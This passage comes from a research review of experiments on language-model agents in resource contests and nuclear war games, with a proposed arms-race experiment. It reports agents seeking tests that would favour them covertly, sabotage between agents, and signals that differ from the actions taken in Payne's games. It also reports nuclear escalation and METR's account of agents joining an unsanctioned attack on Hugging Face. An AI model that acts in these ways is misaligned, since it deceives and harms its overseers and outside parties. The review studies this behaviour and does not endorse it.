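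In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled their dispute by testing whose version ran best, and the losers gave up their tasks. The agent writing in the language most likely to win had looked for tests that would favor it without seeming to. Powell's account of indivisible prizes suggests that such contests fail because the loser may refuse to hand over the prize. The losing agents may have complied because their instructions mattered less to them than survival does to a state.

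Anthropic also found a commons problem when it asked agents to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that checked the queue 30 times a second, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Each agent may have sped up because the others had, or many copies of one model may have made the same bad choice at the same time. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name. Hoarding by copies of one model is therefore weak evidence that they are reacting to each other.

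### Attacking without arming

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) directly tests the decision to attack. In each period, every agent either attacks or does nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. All the agents gain from restraint, but one that expects an attack has a reason to strike first. Early war was common in the basic game and in versions that added a third agent, a known final period or public messages.

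The paper interprets this as a sign that agents often resolve their uncertainty at once instead of drifting into conflict. That would count against the spiral model, in which fear builds up over several rounds, except that agents in this game can't arm and so have no way to frighten each other gradually.

| Experiment | Could agents harm each other? | Could a stockpile protect its owner from attack? | What it bears on |
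|---|---|---|---|
| GovSim, by Piatti and colleagues | No, they could only overuse the resource | No | Tragedy of the commons |
| Public-goods game, by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Yes, within one group | No | Free-riding |
| Energy grid, by Masumori and Ikegami | Yes, they could kill | No, only from hunger | Scarcity, possibly fear |
| Server conflict, by Anthropic | Yes, through sabotage | No, nothing to store | Misread intentions between agents with incompatible goals |
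| Job queue, by Anthropic | Only by crowding each other out | No | Tragedy of the commons |
| *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* | Yes | No, nothing to store | Striking first out of fear |

None of these experiments measured whether agents hoarded more when others hoarded or became able to attack. None varied both how easy it was to attack and how easily agents could tell defense from attack. War games, such as the nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), do involve arms, but the models in them play states.

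### An experiment with the four worlds

A suitable experiment could have two agents each guard an archive for 40 rounds. An agent scores 100 points if its archive survives, minus 0.1 point for every unit of equipment it buys. If neither agent buys equipment or attacks, both score the full 100, so the only thing they can gain from each other is safety.

In each round, an agent can buy up to 10 units of shields, which only defend, or intrusion tools, which only attack. Tools start to work the round after purchase. An agent with working tools may attack, and its chance of success is given by the contest success function mA / (mA + D), where A is the number of its tools and D is the number of its rival's shields. A successful attack erases the rival's archive and puts the rival out of action, while a failed attack destroys the attacker's tools.

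The researchers would set m to 3 in half the runs and 1/3 in the other half, and tell the agents which value applies. A defender would need 270 shields to keep the risk from 10 tools to 10 percent when m is 3, and 30 shields when m is 1/3.

They would also vary what each agent learns about its rival. In half the runs it would see how many shields and how many tools the rival has, and in the other half only the total. Agents could buy the same things in every run, so this would change only what they know. Combining the two variables gives Jervis's four worlds, with roughly these predictions for stockpiles and first attacks:

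| | Attack is easy (m = 3) | Defense is easy (m = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents see only totals** | Largest early purchases, most first attacks | Moderate stockpiles, few attacks |
| **Agents see shields and tools separately** | Some shields as insurance, few tools, few attacks | Smallest stockpiles, almost no attacks |

Researchers need both outcomes because a war ends the stockpiling. If attack is easy and agents strike in the third round, they will have bought little, and their small stockpiles could look like restraint. Researchers should therefore compare purchases in the first few rounds as well as final totals.

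Two further sets of runs would help rule out other explanations. In one, a single agent would face accidents but no rival, which would show how much it buys for its own needs. In the other, two agents would draw on a limited supply but couldn't attack each other, which would show how much they hoard because of scarcity. Only hoarding beyond these levels would be evidence of a security dilemma.

Because copies of a model tend to act alike, some runs should replace one agent with a script. The script could add 20 units halfway through some of these runs and none in the others. If the real agent ends up with 12 more units when the script adds 20 than when it adds none, it has added 0.6 units for each unit the script added, and two agents like it would soon stop adding units. If it ends up with 22 more, it has added 1.1 units for each of the script's, and two such agents would keep adding them.

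If agents attacked first in 40 percent of runs in one world and 20 percent in another, researchers would need about 80 runs in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent level. They should also test several wordings, including some that present the task as ordinary server maintenance, because a single sentence about a game may have greatly changed GPT-4o's behavior.

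The theory would fail this test if agents bought as much when they could see that their rival had only shields as when they saw just a total. Uncertainty about the rival's equipment then wouldn't explain their hoarding. They might instead be hoarding out of a habit learned in training, and better monitoring would do little to stop them.

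## Do language-model agents escalate in simulated arms races and crises?

In most experiments where language-model agents can build up arms, each agent plays the government of a country. The agents choose among diplomatic and military actions, often including nuclear ones, and researchers record how much they escalate.

### Arming without a crisis

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early war game among language-model agents. Eight agents running the same model each governed a fictional country based on a real one. In each of 14 turns, an agent could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade negotiations to a nuclear strike. A separate model then described the consequences to all the agents. The researchers ran the game ten times with each of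 five models from each of three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack, and a neutral start with no initial event.

They scored every action by its severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping things as they were, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear escalation. The agents never saw these scores. From the neutral start, the results were:

| Model | Violent actions per run | Nuclear actions per run | Average score per country per turn |
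|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.4 | 1.2 | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 6.0 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 16.3 | 20.4 | 19.1 |

GPT-4-Base, unlike the other models, had no training to follow instructions or avoid harm. It once generated the words "We have it! Let's use it" as the justification for a nuclear attack.

The average score is a poor measure of how dangerous a model was. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4-Base, although GPT-4-Base took 17 times as many nuclear actions. GPT-4 took no violent actions, and only about 4 of its 9.8 points came from non-violent escalation, so posturing accounts for most of its score. The scale also gives de-escalation little weight. An agent needs two de-escalating actions to offset one act of posturing and thirty to offset a nuclear strike, so even a mostly peaceful agent can have a positive score.

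The evidence of arming is clearer, since military capacity rose with every model and from every starting point. It rose even though agents could also disarm, which made their countries more stable and more influential. Rivera and colleagues call this an arms-race dynamic. But the eight agents in each simulation were copies of one model, so they may have armed because they shared a tendency to do so, not in response to each other.

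When asked directly whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, eight newer models each advised against it at least 99 percent of the time in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The study used 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every version five times, for about 380,000 answers in all. However, the models answered single questions, with no rival arming in reply. The two options were to pursue "proliferation" or "non-proliferation", which may have hinted at the approved answer.

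The same models were much less cooperative about arms control. Depending on the model, they advised against cooperating with an agreement in about 41 to 72 percent of answers. When the researchers repeated a small sample of questions with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A hunter in the Stag Hunt who will stay at his post if the others do is also cooperating conditionally, and a questionnaire that offers only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" could record him as refusing.

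### Nuclear threats and nuclear use

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. One country had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army.

Each turn, both leaders announced what they would do and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Territory shifted towards whichever side had chosen the more aggressive action, and a large enough lead won the game. A nuclear action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally turning into a more severe one, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

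| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached a threat of strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games. That figure may overstate how often anyone used a nuclear weapon, because it counts every action at or above that level, including merely threatening a strategic attack.

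In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, by contrast, every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the gap can't simply be a difference between models. Part of the gap comes from repetition. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include nuclear use. To reach 95 percent of games, the chance would have to be about 9 percent per choice.

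The rules probably explain much of the remaining difference. A leader in Payne's game lost territory when it was less aggressive than its opponent, while a model answering a questionnaire had nothing to gain or lose.

### What a deadline changes

Twelve of Payne's games had a deadline and nine didn't. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances (counting both sides when it played itself) and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six. In the main text, Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars to accidents that escalated its less extreme nuclear choices, although some footnotes describe the wars as deliberate. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war on purpose.

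A leader that is behind on the last turn will lose if it holds back. If it cares only about winning, a nuclear strike is worthwhile even with a small chance of reversing the result. Without a deadline, it might still recover later.

But Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's. Some of the deadline games were about a regime's survival or the fear of a first strike, which might have made GPT-5.2 more aggressive even without a deadline. Claude's typical peak level was the same with and without a deadline.

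*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* isolates the effect better, because it varied only what the agents were told about the game's length. In each of up to ten periods, two agents chose whether to attack or do nothing. When they weren't told how long the game would last, 65 percent of 80 games ended in war. When they were told it would last exactly ten periods, all 80 games ended in war, and 60 of those wars began in the first period.

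Many agents justified this by reasoning backwards. In the last period, an agent has no future cooperation to protect, so it should attack. If both agents expect that, they have no reason to wait in the ninth period either, and so on back to the first.

This argument works only because the prompt ranked attacking a peaceful opponent above mutual peace, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Stag Hunt, players can keep cooperating even if they know when the game will end, so the 80 wars are weak evidence of how security seekers would behave.

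### Signals, deception and restraint

The models playing leaders in Payne's simulations often did something other than what they had announced. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it usually escalated further than it had announced. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign on the next. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack.

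Payne describes the deception as spontaneous. Nobody told the models to lie, but they had to choose a public signal and a private action separately, which suggested that the two could differ.

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of choices. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. But the rules didn't make nuclear use inevitable. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling, even though one of them was slowly losing territory.

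Communication seems to have helped the agents avoid war in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*. When they could send public messages, the share of games that ended in war fell from 65 to 42.5 percent. One GPT-5 agent proposed that each side announce any attack one period in advance, so that neither had to fear a surprise.

The extra peace must have come mainly from the agents knowing that they would be able to talk, rather than from such reassurances. All but one of the wars, with or without messages, began in the first period, and agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on.

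### Were the agents afraid of each other?

Some of the reasons models gave sound like the security dilemma. In Rivera and colleagues' game, GPT-3.5 played a country called Red and wrote that a neighbor's new nuclear weapons threatened Red's security. It decided on a full nuclear attack to remove the threat and also to "establish Red's dominance in the region". Because it gave both motives, even its own explanation doesn't show whether it was playing a frightened security seeker or a greedy actor.

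Claude sometimes recognized that it was in a spiral. In one of Payne's games it wrote that "both sides may be misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning", and it de-escalated. In another, against a copy of itself, it warned of a dangerous spiral but then followed the deterrence model, choosing a large nuclear campaign because backing down would show every rival that pressure worked. The first game fits Butterfield's hope that understanding the other side's fear might prevent conflict, but the second does not.

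Fear is easier to detect when researchers change something that should increase it. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* did this by adding a third agent, which raised the share of games ending in war from 65 to 81 percent. Part of the increase would be expected even without more fear, because a third agent is one more that might attack. If each agent independently attacked half the time, 75 percent of two-agent games and 87.5 percent of three-agent games would end in war. With GPT-5 Mini, the actual figures were 75 percent and 95 percent. The three-agent figure represents 19 games out of 20, and its difference from 87.5 percent is small enough to be chance.

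Claude Sonnet's result is harder to explain that way. Two Sonnet agents never went to war in 20 games, but groups of three did in 6 of 20. When agents in the larger group held back, they often cited the risk that the others would attack at the same time.

In many other cases, the rivalry was already in the prompts. In Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario, only the recent events were neutral. The prompts still described some countries as wanting to change the world order and others as wanting to preserve it. Payne made one side the aggressor in every game, and told the leader of the more advanced country that its opponent had a dangerously high tolerance for risk. In the games about a rising and a declining power, the models always argued that they had to act before the balance shifted. This is the reasoning behind preventive war, but the rising power had been told in the scenario that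 its opportunity might not come again.

Payne answers that different models behaved very differently in the same roles. This is good evidence that the roles didn't determine everything, but it doesn't show that agents would come to see each other as threats if nobody had cast them as rivals.

The name of a country can also change a model's answer. Jensen and colleagues put different states into identical crisis scenarios. The models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policy, since the models often mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first when they advised China. But the difference also means their answers depend partly on what people have written about each country. An AI agent guarding its own archive would have no national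 role to imitate, though it might imitate stories about AI.

The rules and roles seem to explain more of the escalation than fear does. Sonnet's reaction to a third agent is the best evidence of fear, but it comes from 20 games in which no agent could build up arms.

### Would people have done the same?

Rivera and colleagues suspect that the models learned to escalate from the literature on international relations, which is more about how conflicts grow than how they subside. They note that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious.

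In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a two-round game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game for comparison, with one model simulating a whole team.

GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were no closer to the experts. The models were more cautious than the experts in some ways and more aggressive in others. In the first round, they were more likely to hold fire unless the other side fired first, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI-enabled weapon select targets. After an accidental clash, all three models were more likely than the experts to increase arms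 production.

The models were poor at imitating different kinds of people. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the teams' actions, and the players' discussions were unrealistically harmonious.

All three models are now old, and newer studies have mostly compared models with each other. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted Rivera and colleagues' game to more realistic conflicts in several regions, with different models and actions. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and recommend collecting some from experts. Until someone does, we can't conclude from a high rate of nuclear threats that current models are more aggressive than the people they might advise.

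Small changes can also have large or surprising effects. When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities to the briefing, including an instruction to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese ships more often. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. In their own tests, they asked a model each crisis question five times, and it gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the questions. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

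It is also unclear whether the agents treated the scenario as real. Rivera and colleagues told their agents that their actions would have real consequences and didn't mention a simulation, but the models may still have recognized it as one. In the energy experiment described earlier, GPT-4o attacked much less often when its prompt called the situation a game. In a war game, treating the scenario as a simulation could instead make a model more likely to launch a nuclear strike, because nobody would die.

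A model that plays Red in a war game loses nothing when Red is destroyed, even if it believes the scenario is real. An agent whose only task is to guard an archive, however, would fail at that task if the archive were erased. War games are therefore better evidence of how models reason about conflict between states than of what they would do to protect their own resources.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 many OpenAI agents took part in a real, unsanctioned attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which they coordinated through a shared message board. The agents cooperated against an outside target, so the incident is not evidence of rivalry among them.
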